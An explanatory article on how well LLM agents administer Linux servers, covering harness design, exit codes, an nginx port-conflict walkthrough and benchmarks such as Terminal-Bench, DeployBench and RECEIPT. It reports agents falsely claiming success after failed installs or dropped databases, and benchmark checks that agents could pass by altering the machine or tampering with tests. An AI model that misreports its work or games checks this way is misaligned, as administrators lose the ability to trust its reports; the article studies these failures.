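# How well LLM agents administer Linux servers, and where they need a human

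## What does a Linux administration agent do?

A Linux administration agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to manage a computer running Linux, the operating system on a large share of the internet's servers. Someone types a request in ordinary language, such as "the website is down, find out why". The agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it has an answer or has changed something on the machine. It does the daily jobs of a human system administrator, such as checking which programs are running and how full the disk is, reading the logs after a failure, and restarting a service that has stopped.

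### The loop and the harness

A language model only takes in and produces text, so a program called the harness runs commands for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, the current directory and the user's request. One of these tools is a shell tool, which takes a command, a directory to run it in and a time limit. The model replies with either a tool request or a message to the user. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message and no tool request.

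The harness ends the loop after that last message because the model has made no further requests. Nothing in the loop itself checks the server to see whether the job is done, so the loop ends even if the message is false.

The model's view of the machine also depends on what the harness passes on. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and server logs are long. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's hosted version of the shell tool, the model sets an output limit for each command, and the platform keeps the beginning and end of the output and marks where it cut the middle. This is a reasonable way to save space, but the one line that explains a failure can be in the missing part. The agent then has to notice the mark and request a smaller portion of the output.

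People who use a model for this work give it different levels of access to the server. Many run the commands themselves, paste the output into a chat window and decide whether to follow the model's advice. Others connect the model to a read-only tool, like the one in Fedora Magazine's *Talk to your Fedora system with the Linux MCP Server!*. An agent with its own shell can do whatever its user account can do, unless the harness or the system stops it.

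### What passes between the agent and the machine

The shell is the program that interprets typed commands; Bash is the usual one on Linux. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the shell from the runtime, which is the files, processes and permissions that commands act on. The distinction matters because the runtime persists. Unlike a wrong sentence in a chat, a wrong command leaves the machine in a different state for every command after it.

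A running command can read from standard input, and it writes results to standard output and error messages to standard error. Standard input carries replies such as the "y" that someone types after "Are you sure?", which an agent's harness may or may not be able to supply. When the command ends, it returns a number called the exit status. According to *3.7.5 Exit Status* in GNU's Bash manual, 0 means success and anything else means failure. The status is 127 when the shell cannot find the command, 126 when it finds the file but cannot execute it, and 128 plus the signal number when a signal kills the process. A status of 137 therefore points to signal 9, the forced kill.

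A return code describes the result of a command, not necessarily the state of the server. For example, `systemctl status` returns 3 for a stopped service even though the command itself worked. When a user asked about this on a mailing list, Poettering (2018), in *Return codes of systemctl (status)*, endorsed the advice to use `systemctl is-active` to check whether a service is running. Poettering is a lead developer of systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions.

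Every command runs as some user. An ordinary account can list processes but cannot stop other users' processes or edit system settings. The root account can do nearly anything, and `sudo` runs a single command as root. According to *journalctl(1)*, only root and members of a few groups can read the system's central log by default. An agent on a restricted account may therefore miss some of the evidence. Giving it root access lets it see everything, but also lets it delete that evidence.

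Most routine inspection uses a small set of commands. A process is a running program, which Linux identifies by a number called the PID. A port is a numbered endpoint where a process accepts network connections.

| Question | Command | What it prints |
|---|---|---|
| What is running? | `ps aux`, `top` | Processes with PID, owner, processor and memory use; `top` keeps refreshing |
| Which process is listening on which port? | `ss -ltnp` | Listening TCP ports and the processes behind them |
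| Is the disk full? | `df -h` | Size, used and free space of each file system |
| Is a service up? | `systemctl status nginx` | Its state and most recent log lines |
| What did the service log? | `journalctl -u nginx` | The log entries of that service |
| Did the kernel report trouble? | `dmesg`, `journalctl -k` | Messages from the core of the operating system, such as disk errors |

### A web server that will not start

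Suppose the request is "nginx won't start, please fix it". Nginx is a widely used web server, and web servers normally listen on port 80. A user on the nginx mailing list had this common problem on a Debian machine, in the thread *Is there a conflict between Debian Bullseye and nginx?*. The outputs below are shortened and the PIDs and dates are invented, but nginx does print this error. Lines that start with a dollar sign are commands.

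```
$ systemctl status nginx
   Active: failed (Result: exit-code)
```

The agent should infer from this that nginx tried to start and exited with an error, but it does not yet know the cause. DigitalOcean's *Apache Network Error AH00072*, a guide to the same fault in the Apache web server, notes that the status output often contains the whole diagnosis and recommends checking the logs when it does not.

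```
$ sudo journalctl -u nginx -n 20 --no-pager
nginx[2203]: [emerg] bind() to 0.0.0.0:80 failed (98: Address already in use)
systemd[1]: nginx.service: Failed with result 'exit-code'.
```

Nginx tried to bind to port 80, but another process was already using it, so restarting nginx would only produce the same log line. If the log had pointed to a full disk or a process killed for lack of memory, the agent would have run `df` or `dmesg` next. The cause is still only partly known, because the log line doesn't name the process that holds the port.

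```
$ sudo ss -ltnp 'sport = :80'
LISTEN   *:80   users:(("apache2",pid=1187,fd=4))
```

The options, documented in *ss(8)*, limit the output to listening TCP sockets, show ports as numbers and add the process using each socket. Without root, the process column would probably be empty, because an ordinary user cannot inspect another user's processes. Apache, PID 1187, is using the port.

```
$ ps -o pid,ppid,user,lstart,args -p 1187
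 PID  PPID USER  STARTED                   COMMAND
1187     1 root  Mon Sep 14 06:02:11 2026  /usr/sbin/apache2 -k start
```

Apache has been running since September under process 1, systemd, so it looks like a regular service that somebody set up rather than a process left over from a crashed program. Orphaned processes can also end up under process 1, so a careful agent would check with `systemctl status 1187`. Arch Linux's *systemctl(1)* shows that the command accepts a PID as well as a service name.

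### From looking to changing

Every command so far was read-only, so if the agent had misread an output, it would only have given a wrong answer. The obvious next step would change the system.

```
$ sudo systemctl stop apache2
$ sudo systemctl start nginx
$ systemctl is-active nginx
active
```

The request is now fulfilled in the literal sense. The Debian user on the mailing list had reached the same point, where nginx started once Apache was stopped, but then Apache could not start. Whether that counts as a repair depends on what Apache was being used for.

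Before running the first of those three lines, a person would want to know which sites Apache serves, whether anyone is using them, and why both servers are installed. Stopping Apache is right if someone is replacing it with nginx, but if nginx was meant to receive requests and pass them to Apache, the proper repair is to move Apache to another port. A person can find out some of this with more read-only commands. `apache2ctl -S` lists the configured sites, `ss` can show open connections, and `systemctl is-enabled apache2` shows whether Apache starts at boot, which would bring the conflict back at the next restart. But the decision about which server should have port 80 may be recorded somewhere other than the machine, such as in an email, or known only to a colleague.

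People skip this step too. On the support forum of Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates for websites, the user rgrz (2018) met the same error, was fairly sure that nothing else could be using port 80, and killed everything on it. Someone replied in the thread *Nginx* that nobody could now tell what the other process had been, and recommended running `fuser`, which finds the processes using a port, without the `-k` option that kills them.

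Stopping Apache is a state-changing command. Someone can undo it by stopping nginx and starting Apache again, though visitors get errors until then. A destructive command has effects that are impossible or very hard to undo. Running `apt purge apache2` would also free port 80, but it would delete Apache's system-wide configuration files, which is destructive unless there is a backup.

A program's name is a poor guide to whether a command only displays information or also changes the system, so you have to read the whole command line, including the options. `ss` displays sockets, but `ss -K` forcibly closes them. `journalctl` prints logs, but with `--vacuum-time=1d` it deletes archived log files more than a day old.

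### How a benchmark scores an agent

To measure how well agents do such work, researchers set up a machine with a known problem, give the agent written instructions, and check the result. The machine is usually a container, an isolated Linux environment that they can build identically for every attempt and delete afterwards. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trial as one attempt at a task, and the outcome as the state of the environment when the trial ends. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

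In the nginx example, an outcome check would request a page from port 80 to see whether nginx answers. The run that took Apache's sites offline would also pass that check. Only a test that also covered Apache would catch the outage, so a success rate is only as reliable as the checks used to measure it.

*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) started from 80,870 terminal sessions that people had recorded and published, and used models to turn the usable ones into tasks. Each task has a container, an instruction describing the desired final state, and a set of tests. The researchers kept a task only if its tests passed a known solution and failed both an untouched machine and deliberately incomplete solutions. That left 1,530 tasks, and they reviewed a harder subset of 200 by hand. Eight models from the spring of 2026 passed between 49.0% and 62.5% of the subset. The tests check only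 the final state, so an agent can pass without using the same commands as the human, and the agents that passed mostly used quite different ones.

These are general command-line tasks, and many are closer to software development than to running a server. The filtering also removed recordings that contained destructive commands. The scores are therefore fair evidence of how well agents complete terminal tasks, but very weak evidence of how well they avoid damage.

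In other tasks, the agent answers a question about the machine instead of changing it. Inspect Evals' *AgentBench*, a reimplementation of an older test set, includes questions such as how many users belong to at least two groups, and in most cases compares the agent's reply with a stored answer. The original version mostly ran a script on the machine after the agent had finished and took the result as correct, so an agent could pass by altering the machine to match its answer. For example, an agent asked how often a program writes to a log file could install its own program that writes at an interval it chose. The maintainers also found mistakes in the scripts, including one that counted users in exactly four groups when the question was about at least four.

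An agent's score also depends on the whole set-up. Using the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, Chu and colleagues measured pass rates from 45.0% to 62.5% across four harnesses. Part of that spread came from runs in which the testing software failed before the agent could begin. Excluding those runs, pass rates ranged from 57.3% to 64.8%. Hardware can also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, results on one terminal benchmark differed by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced configurations. Small leaderboard gaps between two agents therefore deserve little weight.

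Then there is the question of what an average hides. Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so careful evaluators run each task several times. Take two invented agents and four faults, with ten trials of each:

| | Port conflict | Full disk | Bad configuration | Crashed process | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 75% |
| Agent B | 7/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 75% |

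The two agents have the same average success rate. An administrator can work around agent A's failures by not assigning it crashed processes, but agent B can fail at any kind of task. If agent B's trials are independent and its true success rate is 7 in 10, it has about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of fixing three port conflicts in a row, and less than a 3% chance of fixing ten in a row.

Some evaluations instead report the chance of at least one success in several attempts, which is about 97% for agent B and three port conflicts. That figure is useful to a programmer who can discard two bad drafts and keep the good one. It applies poorly to a live server, because a benchmark starts every trial in a fresh container, whereas a second attempt on a live server starts with whatever changes the first one made.

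## Can agents choose the right command for a simple request?

When a single command can satisfy a request, the best small models that run on one consumer graphics card choose a correct command about four times in five. Longer terminal jobs are harder. The best commercial models complete about two thirds of the tasks in recent versions of Terminal-Bench, the standard benchmark for such work, and only part of that benchmark involves running servers.

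### One request, one command

A company may not want to send the contents of its servers to an outside AI provider, so Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens of KU Leuven in Belgium tested models that a company can run on its own hardware. Their February 2026 workshop paper, *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, covers 22 open models (models that anyone can download) with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

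The requests came from InterCode-ALFA, a set of 300 short tasks in English, most of which need only one command. Each task has two reference commands. A model had three turns per attempt. It proposed commands, the test program ran them in a container, and the model received the output and exit status before its next turn. Every model attempted every task three times, and a task counted as solved only if at least two attempts succeeded. The researchers ran the whole test with each of ten prompts, for a total of 198,000 attempts.

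The table shows the results for the plainest prompt, which simply requested a Bash command for the task. The means are unweighted.

| Size (billion parameters) | Models | Mean success rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 | 24% | 7% | 44% |
| 3–4 | 4 | 59% | 50% | 73% |
| 7–8 | 6 | 58% | 26% | 75% |
| 12–14 | 5 | 74% | 67% | 80% |
| 27–32 | 4 | 71% | 63% | 78% |

Larger models solve more tasks, up to about 14 billion parameters. The gains probably stop there because the researchers had to store the largest models' parameters at much lower precision to fit them on the graphics card. Model family also matters a lot. Qwen3-4B solved 73% of the tasks, while Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters solved 70%. The best result in the study was 82%, from Qwen3-14B with a slightly longer prompt that explained the rules and the number of turns.

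Jacobs and colleagues didn't test larger commercial models, which would presumably do better. For someone who has to use a local model, even the best one fails on nearly one simple request in five.

### Why extra help lowered some scores

Some prompts included pages from the manual, which lowered the average success rate from 60% to 56%. For each request, a search program chose two of 981 pages by comparing their text with the request, and it found a relevant page only 23% of the time. Relevant pages raised success by 3.6%, but irrelevant ones lowered it by 6.4% and were more than three times as common. When the researchers used the reference solution to help choose pages, which no real system could do, the average was still only 62%.

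Worked examples did far more harm, lowering the average to 37%. The test program cut off long examples to save space, which affected 55% of them, and models often tried to complete the unfinished example instead of doing the task. Unrelated examples also led models to the wrong tool, such as `ln`, which creates a link to a file, when the task needed `cp`, which copies it. On a real server, that mistake could be serious. A link made in place of a backup copy gives access to the same data as the original, so overwriting the original also changes the "backup".

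Step-by-step prompting, which requires the model to write out its reasoning before giving a command, made 16 of the 22 models worse. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters fell from 52% to 28%. Part of the problem was that the rest of the prompt called for a direct answer, which contradicted the instruction to reason first. The Llama models also tended to write Bash scripts with comments instead of reasoning. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters rose from 50% to 59%, and it analysed the task and listed possible approaches before answering.

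Manuals and reasoning may still help models. Jacobs and colleagues attribute most of the problems with retrieved documents to their own simple set-up, and the Qwen3 models, which did best overall, reason before answering even when not told to. An agent with a shell can also run `man` when it needs a particular page, so it doesn't have to rely on a poor search beforehand.

### How to check whether a command was right

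AgentBench, the older test set that Inspect Evals reimplemented, includes the question of how many hidden files are in `/home`, "not including subdirectories". On Linux, a file is hidden if its name starts with a dot. Suppose `/home` contains two hidden files, `.notes` and `.profile`, a hidden directory, `.cache`, and an ordinary directory, `alice`. Two quite different commands give the right answer:

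```
$ ls -1Ap /home | grep '^\.' | grep -v '/$' | wc -l
2
$ find /home -maxdepth 1 -type f -name '.*' | wc -l
2
```

The first lists the directory, keeps the names that start with a dot, drops the directories and counts what remains. The second searches one level deep for regular files whose names start with a dot. Inspect Evals uses the first as its example solution, in place of this command from the original benchmark:

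```
$ ls -a /home | grep "^\." | wc -l
5
```

It looks much like the first command, but it also counts `.cache` and the entries `.` and `..`, which stand for the directory itself and its parent. A check that compared the text of the commands would rate this wrong answer above the correct `find` command. So researchers run the commands and compare the results.

Two good commands that give the same result on one machine can give different results on another. If `/home` held a hidden symbolic link (a pointer to another file), the `ls` version would count it and the `find` version would not. Jacobs and colleagues excluded twelve of the 300 tasks because the two reference commands conflicted or because neither left a result that the test program could detect.

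For the other tasks, the researchers compared the printed output, the changes to files, or both, depending on the request. Earlier versions of the benchmark tracked file changes only in certain test directories, which did not include `/etc`. The researchers point out that the command `ls;rm -rf /etc` would therefore have received full marks for a request to list files, even though it deletes the system's configuration after printing the correct list.

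Jacobs and colleagues extended the tracking to almost the whole file system, including changes of ownership and permissions. They found 18 tasks that the older method had scored wrongly because it missed such changes. But when a request calls only for printed output, their formula has no term for file changes, so the same destructive command would apparently still pass. When a request involves changing files, an unwanted new file lowers the score as much as a deleted one. The researchers acknowledge that their score ignores how serious an unexpected change is, and suggest adding a separate safety measure.

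Comparing printed output is also inexact. The test program converts both outputs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and accepts the answer if the lists are similar enough. To check this method, the researchers wrote realistic wrong commands, such as one that deletes every file in a directory instead of only the text files. The method reached an F1 score of about 0.80, where 1 would mean accepting every correct command and rejecting every wrong one. A gap of two or three points between models in this study therefore means little. The tracking also doesn't cover running processes, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether a model would stop the right one.

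The AgentBench questions are closer to an administrator's daily work, but Inspect Evals gives scores only for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The original researchers reported 42.4% on 144 tasks. In the Inspect Evals version, GPT-4 scored 69.2% on 26 practice tasks and 36% on 25 test tasks, each with a margin of more than 9 points. Samples that small are a weak basis for any judgement, and GPT-4 is too old to represent current agents.

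### From one command to a whole job

Jacobs and colleagues chose short tasks partly because small models would have solved too few of those in Terminal-Bench. They cite a run of an early version of that benchmark in which Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family as their best one, completed only 6.6% of tasks. Choosing a command is a small part of a job that takes dozens, each depending on what the previous ones did.

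Terminal-Bench tasks have the same parts as TerminalWorld tasks. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks in fields including system administration, security, software engineering and machine learning, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The best agents scored below 65% when the paper on that version, *Terminal-Bench* (2026), came out.

An average like that covers very different tasks. simonw (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0*, an informal analysis of 10,947 trials from 27 combinations of agent and model, broke the results down by task. These are some of the tasks nearest to server work:

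| Task | Trials passed |
|---|---|
| `git-leak-recovery` | 121 of 123 |
| `nginx-request-logging` | 118 of 123 |
| `log-summary-date-ranges` | 115 of 123 |
| `db-wal-recovery` | 27 of 123 |

By February 2026, agents of widely varying quality could set up request logging in nginx about 96% of the time. They did much worse at recovering a database from its write-ahead log, the file where a database records changes before applying them. Half of the 96 failed trials on that task ran out of time, so the score partly reflects the time limit.

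Some failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. The announcement of version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) identified nine tasks that depended on outside software or websites that had since changed, and others that were too sensitive to hardware or network settings. After the repairs, Claude Code's score with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%, with no change to the model. Newer models complete most of the tasks. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra 87.3% on 1 October, with the same harness.

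Terminal-Bench 3.0, from July 2026, has 74 harder tasks in seven domains. According to Terminal-Bench, the best model scored about 34%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.1%, down from 78.9% on version 2.1. Agents' submissions include database snapshots and virtual machine images, but also music scores, engineering models and mathematical proofs. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks in each domain.

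In August, version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks, leaving 66, and gave agents the same eight-hour limit for each. It dropped two of the eight because every model of the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Removing such tasks makes sense for comparing models, but it leaves out work that agents do reliably, so the benchmark probably understates how well they handle routine requests.

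Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists operations as one of seven domains in version 4.0. If the domains were equally large, operations would have about nine tasks, and an agent could fail all of them and still score 86%. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent administers servers.

The published results for version 4.0 also depend on who ran the test. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* gives Anthropic's figures from September. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* gives results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, obtained at about the same time. The third row comes from a leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Snorkel sells AI data and contributes to the benchmark.

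| Source of the scores | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 66.4% | 57.9% |
| Artificial Analysis | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Snorkel AI | 64.8% ± 3.1 | 58.2% ± 2.8 |

Anthropic's model, Opus, leads Astra by 8.5 points in Anthropic's own figures, but the two tie in the independent run. With 66 tasks, that lead is between five and six tasks. Different harnesses may explain some of the discrepancy, since the leaderboard pairs each model with its own maker's harness, Claude Code for Opus and Codex for Astra. An administrator choosing between the two can probably ignore the difference.

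Newer models have changed the top score only slightly. As of late November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Version 4.1 has the same tasks but updated tests. An undated ranking in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* puts Copilot Fusion first on that version with 71.2%.

TerminalWorld uses tasks from ordinary working sessions, which may be a better guide than tasks that experts wrote to be difficult. The best model passed 62.5% of the hand-checked tasks. Chu and colleagues conclude that success on expert-written benchmarks does not fully carry over to this kind of work, so a high Terminal-Bench score does not guarantee success on these tasks.

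### Installing software on a fresh machine

Installing and configuring software is a large part of server work, but a container's builders have usually done much of it already, which hides some of the difficulty. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a research paper, its code and a new Ubuntu Linux virtual machine. The agent had 10 to 60 minutes to install everything the code needed. A hidden test then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments.

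All five models used the same harness, OpenHands. Of the 51 tasks, 19 came from computer systems research, the category closest to server administration.

| Model | All 51 tasks | 19 computer systems tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 31.6% |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 21.1% |

These models are older than the ones at the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and many of the tasks are harder than ordinary server work. Twenty-two tasks need a graphics processor, and the agent has to install its drivers. Five others require building a custom Linux kernel, and the average success rate on those was 24%.

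Of the 255 runs, 181 failed. In 102 of the failed runs, the agent decided to stop before running out of time or steps. In 60 of those 102, almost a quarter of all runs, it reported success, so an administrator who relied on the agent's report would have believed that the software worked.

Most of these agents had run a test first, but it often checked the wrong thing. In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It installed the main package, wrote a small test with a toy model, saw the test pass and reported success. The hidden test ran the paper's own experiment and crashed immediately because a required library was missing. An administrator would make the same mistake by checking that nginx accepts its configuration file without requesting a page.

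Wang and colleagues also looked at what agents did after a command failed. Agents read logs or changed the command 52.9% of the time in successful runs and 36.3% of the time in failed runs, where they more often waited or tried again. This suggests that more time alone wouldn't fix many of the failures. It doesn't prove that reading the logs caused the success, since harder tasks may leave an agent with fewer useful ideas.

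### Side effects on a disposable machine

Most of these tests run in disposable containers, and DeployBench uses a new virtual machine for every task. No one else uses these systems, and they hold no data that anyone would miss. A harmful side effect therefore doesn't lower the agent's score unless a test covers it, as with Apache's sites in the nginx example.

An agent asked to free 5 GB of disk space for tonight's backup could clear out old package downloads or delete last night's backup. A test that only checks the free space with `df` would pass the agent in either case.

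The newer benchmarks don't remove this problem. In Terminal-Bench 3.0, the tests run in a separate container, which receives copies of the files the agent produced. This makes it harder for an agent to cheat by tampering with the tests. But damage elsewhere in the agent's container would probably go undetected unless it also spoiled one of those files.

Bin and colleagues list seven abilities that a terminal agent needs, including controlling side effects and recovering from its own errors. They find that most evaluations focus on the final outcome and measure these two abilities unevenly. According to Business Today, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than the company's recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. This claim may be true, but a score of 66.4% on Terminal-Bench is not evidence for it.

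## Can agents tell what is running and whether a command worked?

An agent can list the processes on a server with one command, but it has a harder time telling what state a process is in and whether its last command did what the agent intended. A program can skip its work, wait for input or die in the background without the agent noticing. This often happens because the harness gives the agent too little information about what happened.

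An agent usually sees nothing until a command ends, and then only the output and exit status, whereas a person at a terminal can watch the program run and see any prompt it displays. Running `ps` doesn't help the agent much, because it shows a process as sleeping whether it is waiting for a database or for someone to press "y".

### The return assumption

Agents assume, without checking, that every command will return within a limited time with the requested action finished. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "return assumption". Many programs break it by first prompting for input, such as a confirmation, a password or a menu choice.

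If the harness has closed the program's standard input, the program reads an end of file, which signals that no more input will come. It then follows its programmed default, which may be to do nothing, go ahead or stop with an error. If the harness has left the input open, the program waits for a reply that never comes, until a time limit ends the wait.

Take `rm -i`, which asks before it deletes each file. In this invented example, `< /dev/null` gives the command an empty input, which has the same effect as a harness that closes it:

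```
$ rm -i access.log.1 access.log.2 < /dev/null
rm: remove regular file 'access.log.1'?
rm: remove regular file 'access.log.2'?
$ echo $?
0
$ ls access.log.*
access.log.1  access.log.2
```

`rm` treated each missing reply as a no and exited with status 0, because declining to delete a file is not an error. An agent that relies on the exit status will report that the old logs are gone. The questions appear in the output, so a careful agent could notice them, but the output doesn't show that nobody answered. The agent may not know that it is using `rm -i`. In one of the researchers' tests, an alias (a shell setting that substitutes one command for another) added `-i` to a plain `rm`.

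When a script gets no answer to a confirmation prompt, going ahead is a worse default than doing nothing. Another test used a script that updates a database and asks for confirmation before rebuilding it. With its input closed, the script went ahead, dropped the database and returned 0. The agent then reported that the rows "are still present".

### How often a program skips its work

To find out how common these defaults are, Yang and colleagues collected 158 commands that ask a question, using 77 programs. Most ran on Ubuntu Linux and 33 on Windows. The researchers ran each command three times in each of three conditions: with the input closed, with an open pipe that nobody wrote to, and with a terminal at which nobody typed. They then checked whether the requested action had happened. Some commands could not run in every condition, so the totals differ between conditions.

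| Outcome | Closed input | Open pipe | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited until the time limit | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Failed with an error status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returned 0 without acting | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted without the confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Finished normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |
| Total | 156 | 157 | 125 |

With closed input, about half the commands failed with an error status, which an agent can see and respond to. Another 18 (11.5% of the total) did nothing but returned 0, the status for success, and these are likely to mislead an agent. They include `docker system prune`, which should delete unused containers and images but removed nothing. Twelve commands acted without confirmation, including `ssh-keygen`, which created a login key with an empty passphrase.

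The researchers chose only commands that ask a question, so the 11.5% is not a failure rate for ordinary commands. With many programs, an agent can also avoid the problem by using an option that turns the questions off, such as the `-y` in `apt install -y`.

An unattended agent normally runs commands with input closed. Seven of the eight harnesses the researchers tested on Linux close it when they have no terminal, as in a scheduled job. The eighth, Terminus 2 (from the makers of Terminal-Bench), types commands into its own terminal session. None of the eight sets `DEBIAN_FRONTEND`, the variable administrators use to stop Debian's package tools from asking questions.

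The harnesses also differ in how they handle slow commands. Claude Code moves a command to the background after 120 seconds, while OpenCode terminates it at that point. Codex CLI returns control to the model after 10 seconds, and three of the eight harnesses have no time limit. An agent that doesn't know which rule applies can't tell whether a slow command is still running.

### What happens in real sessions

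Yang and colleagues also analysed three months of logs from six developers who build and run a commercial document-review agent at one company. The logs cover 107 Claude Code sessions with 91,469 tool calls, of which 52,953 were shell commands on Windows and remote Linux machines.

Of the 39,985 shell commands that the main agents issued, 42.3% related to running web services. Version control, mostly git, made up 22.9%, connections to remote hosts 13.8% and web requests 6.1%. The work closest to server administration was less common. Services (`systemctl` or nginx, for example) accounted for 4.6% of commands, containers and package installation for 3.8% each, and databases for 3.2%. Some commands fall into more than one group.

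About one in 18 of the agents' shell commands (2,910 in total) only checked whether a process was still alive. For example, `kill -0 1187` sends no signal but succeeds if a process with that number exists. These checks don't show whether the process is making progress or is stuck waiting for a password.

The harness stopped only 81 of the 52,953 commands at a time limit, and 27 of those were loops that an agent had written to wait for a build or another unfinished job. But few timeouts are to be expected when the harness closes input, because a program that skips its work returns at once. The paper doesn't report how many production commands returned 0 without acting, which is the number an administrator would most want.

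The closest available evidence comes from 89,047 public benchmark runs, in which researchers found 1,345 commands that waited for input. A quarter of these were waiting for an answer to the same question, about downloading a JavaScript package manager. The researchers then reran 123 different commands that had waited in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 70 waited again. Closing the input ended all 70 waits, and 41 of the commands returned 0, which signals success, but 12 of those 41 had not done their work.

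Another six printed a failure that didn't show in the exit status, because the command line contained a pipe, which passes one program's output to another. By default, Bash returns the status of the last program in the pipe. If an agent runs `./install.sh | tail` to shorten the output and the installation fails, the status is still 0 (success) because `tail` worked.

These logs come from one software team, and the public runs are mostly programming tasks. They show that unanswered questions occur in practice, but not how often an agent on a production server encounters one.

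### Telling the agent that a program is waiting

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, also called Receipt, that leaves the input open and notifies the agent when a program is waiting for it. It gets this information from the kernel, which tracks what every process is waiting for.

Ten times a second, Receipt checks whether each of the command's threads (parts of a program that run on their own) has made a kernel call to read from the command's input or terminal. A thread that is also waiting for something else, such as a network connection, doesn't count. If this lasts for a second, with no new output and almost no processor use, Receipt treats the program as waiting for a reply. It can then interrupt the command and send the agent a short report with the program's name and the last line it printed, which is usually the question. The report also includes a warning that nobody has verified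 what the command did before it stopped.

Receipt detected 102 of 120 Linux commands (85%) that were waiting for input at a terminal, and raised no false alarms on 119 commands that were not. Rules that look for questions in the output detected about two thirds of the waiting commands. A timer that ended any command after one second without output did much worse, because it also stopped 82 of the 119 commands that were not waiting.

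The researchers tested whether the reports help an agent by writing pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version, a program prompts for an answer before it does the required work. A hidden check then tested the final state of the machine. Five open models each attempted 15 of the tasks with this trap three times, for 225 runs per condition.

| What the harness did | Verified successes | False successes | Median run time | Tokens used |
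|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed the input | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 million |
| Left a terminal open | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 million |
| Interrupted the wait, with a one-line notice | 162 | 20 | 66 s | 7.8 million |
| Interrupted the wait, with the full report | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 million |

False claims of success fell from 34 to 9, with no change to the models. Tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, determine the cost. Receipt used about a quarter fewer tokens than an open terminal, but 80% more than closed input. For an administrator, the extra expense over closed input is probably worthwhile, because a false report of success can cost far more than a longer run.

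Telling a model to verify the goal before finishing helped much less. With closed input, one of the five models completed 33 of 45 trap runs and made 6 false claims. With the instruction added, it completed 35 and made 5. A model that follows such an instruction can still check the wrong thing, as many agents did in DeployBench.

Catching false claims afterwards is also difficult. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied two benchmarks unrelated to servers. Agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs in some settings, but in only 3% in another. Language models that judged the transcripts did little better than chance, apparently because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did better on these benchmarks. But when Yang and colleagues trained one the same way and let it flag 10% of the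 runs, it found only 6 of the 34 false successes.

The evidence for the full report is weaker than it looks in the table. In three more models, which the researchers used only for a ranking, closed input led to 33 false successes, the full report to 9 and the one-line notice to 6. The notice also led to more verified successes than the full report, 102 against 94. So most of the benefit may come from keeping the input open and interrupting the wait, and the details in the report may matter less.

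The table covers 15 tasks, each designed to contain a trap, so it can't show how often agents make false claims in normal work. All eight models are old and far weaker than today's leading agents. Stronger models may notice an unanswered question more often, but only if the harness passes it on. The team that built the detector also wrote the tasks, although it stopped changing the detector before writing the last 10 of its 25 pairs.

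Keeping the input open is also risky when the harness types into a terminal. Terminus 2 can queue several lines at once, and in the database task the next line was `cd ..`, a command to change directory. The script read this as the answer to its question and rebuilt the database. Receipt held the line back and showed the agent the question, and the agent answered no. Terminus 2 completed 17 of the 25 trap tasks on its own and all 25 with Receipt, with one run of each task.

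### Commands that change before they run

A harness can also alter the command itself. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this mainly on Windows, where some harnesses lose quotation marks or backslashes when passing the command to the program. On Linux, harnesses usually pass the whole command to Bash as one argument, which appears to be safe. None of 161,214 recorded Codex commands changed.

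Typing the command into an interactive shell is less safe, because Bash gives some characters a special meaning there. With `grep "!important" site.css`, Bash looks for an earlier command that starts with "important" and, if there isn't one, doesn't run the line. The researchers examined public Terminal-Bench runs from two harnesses that work this way and found that such changes affected about 3% of them.

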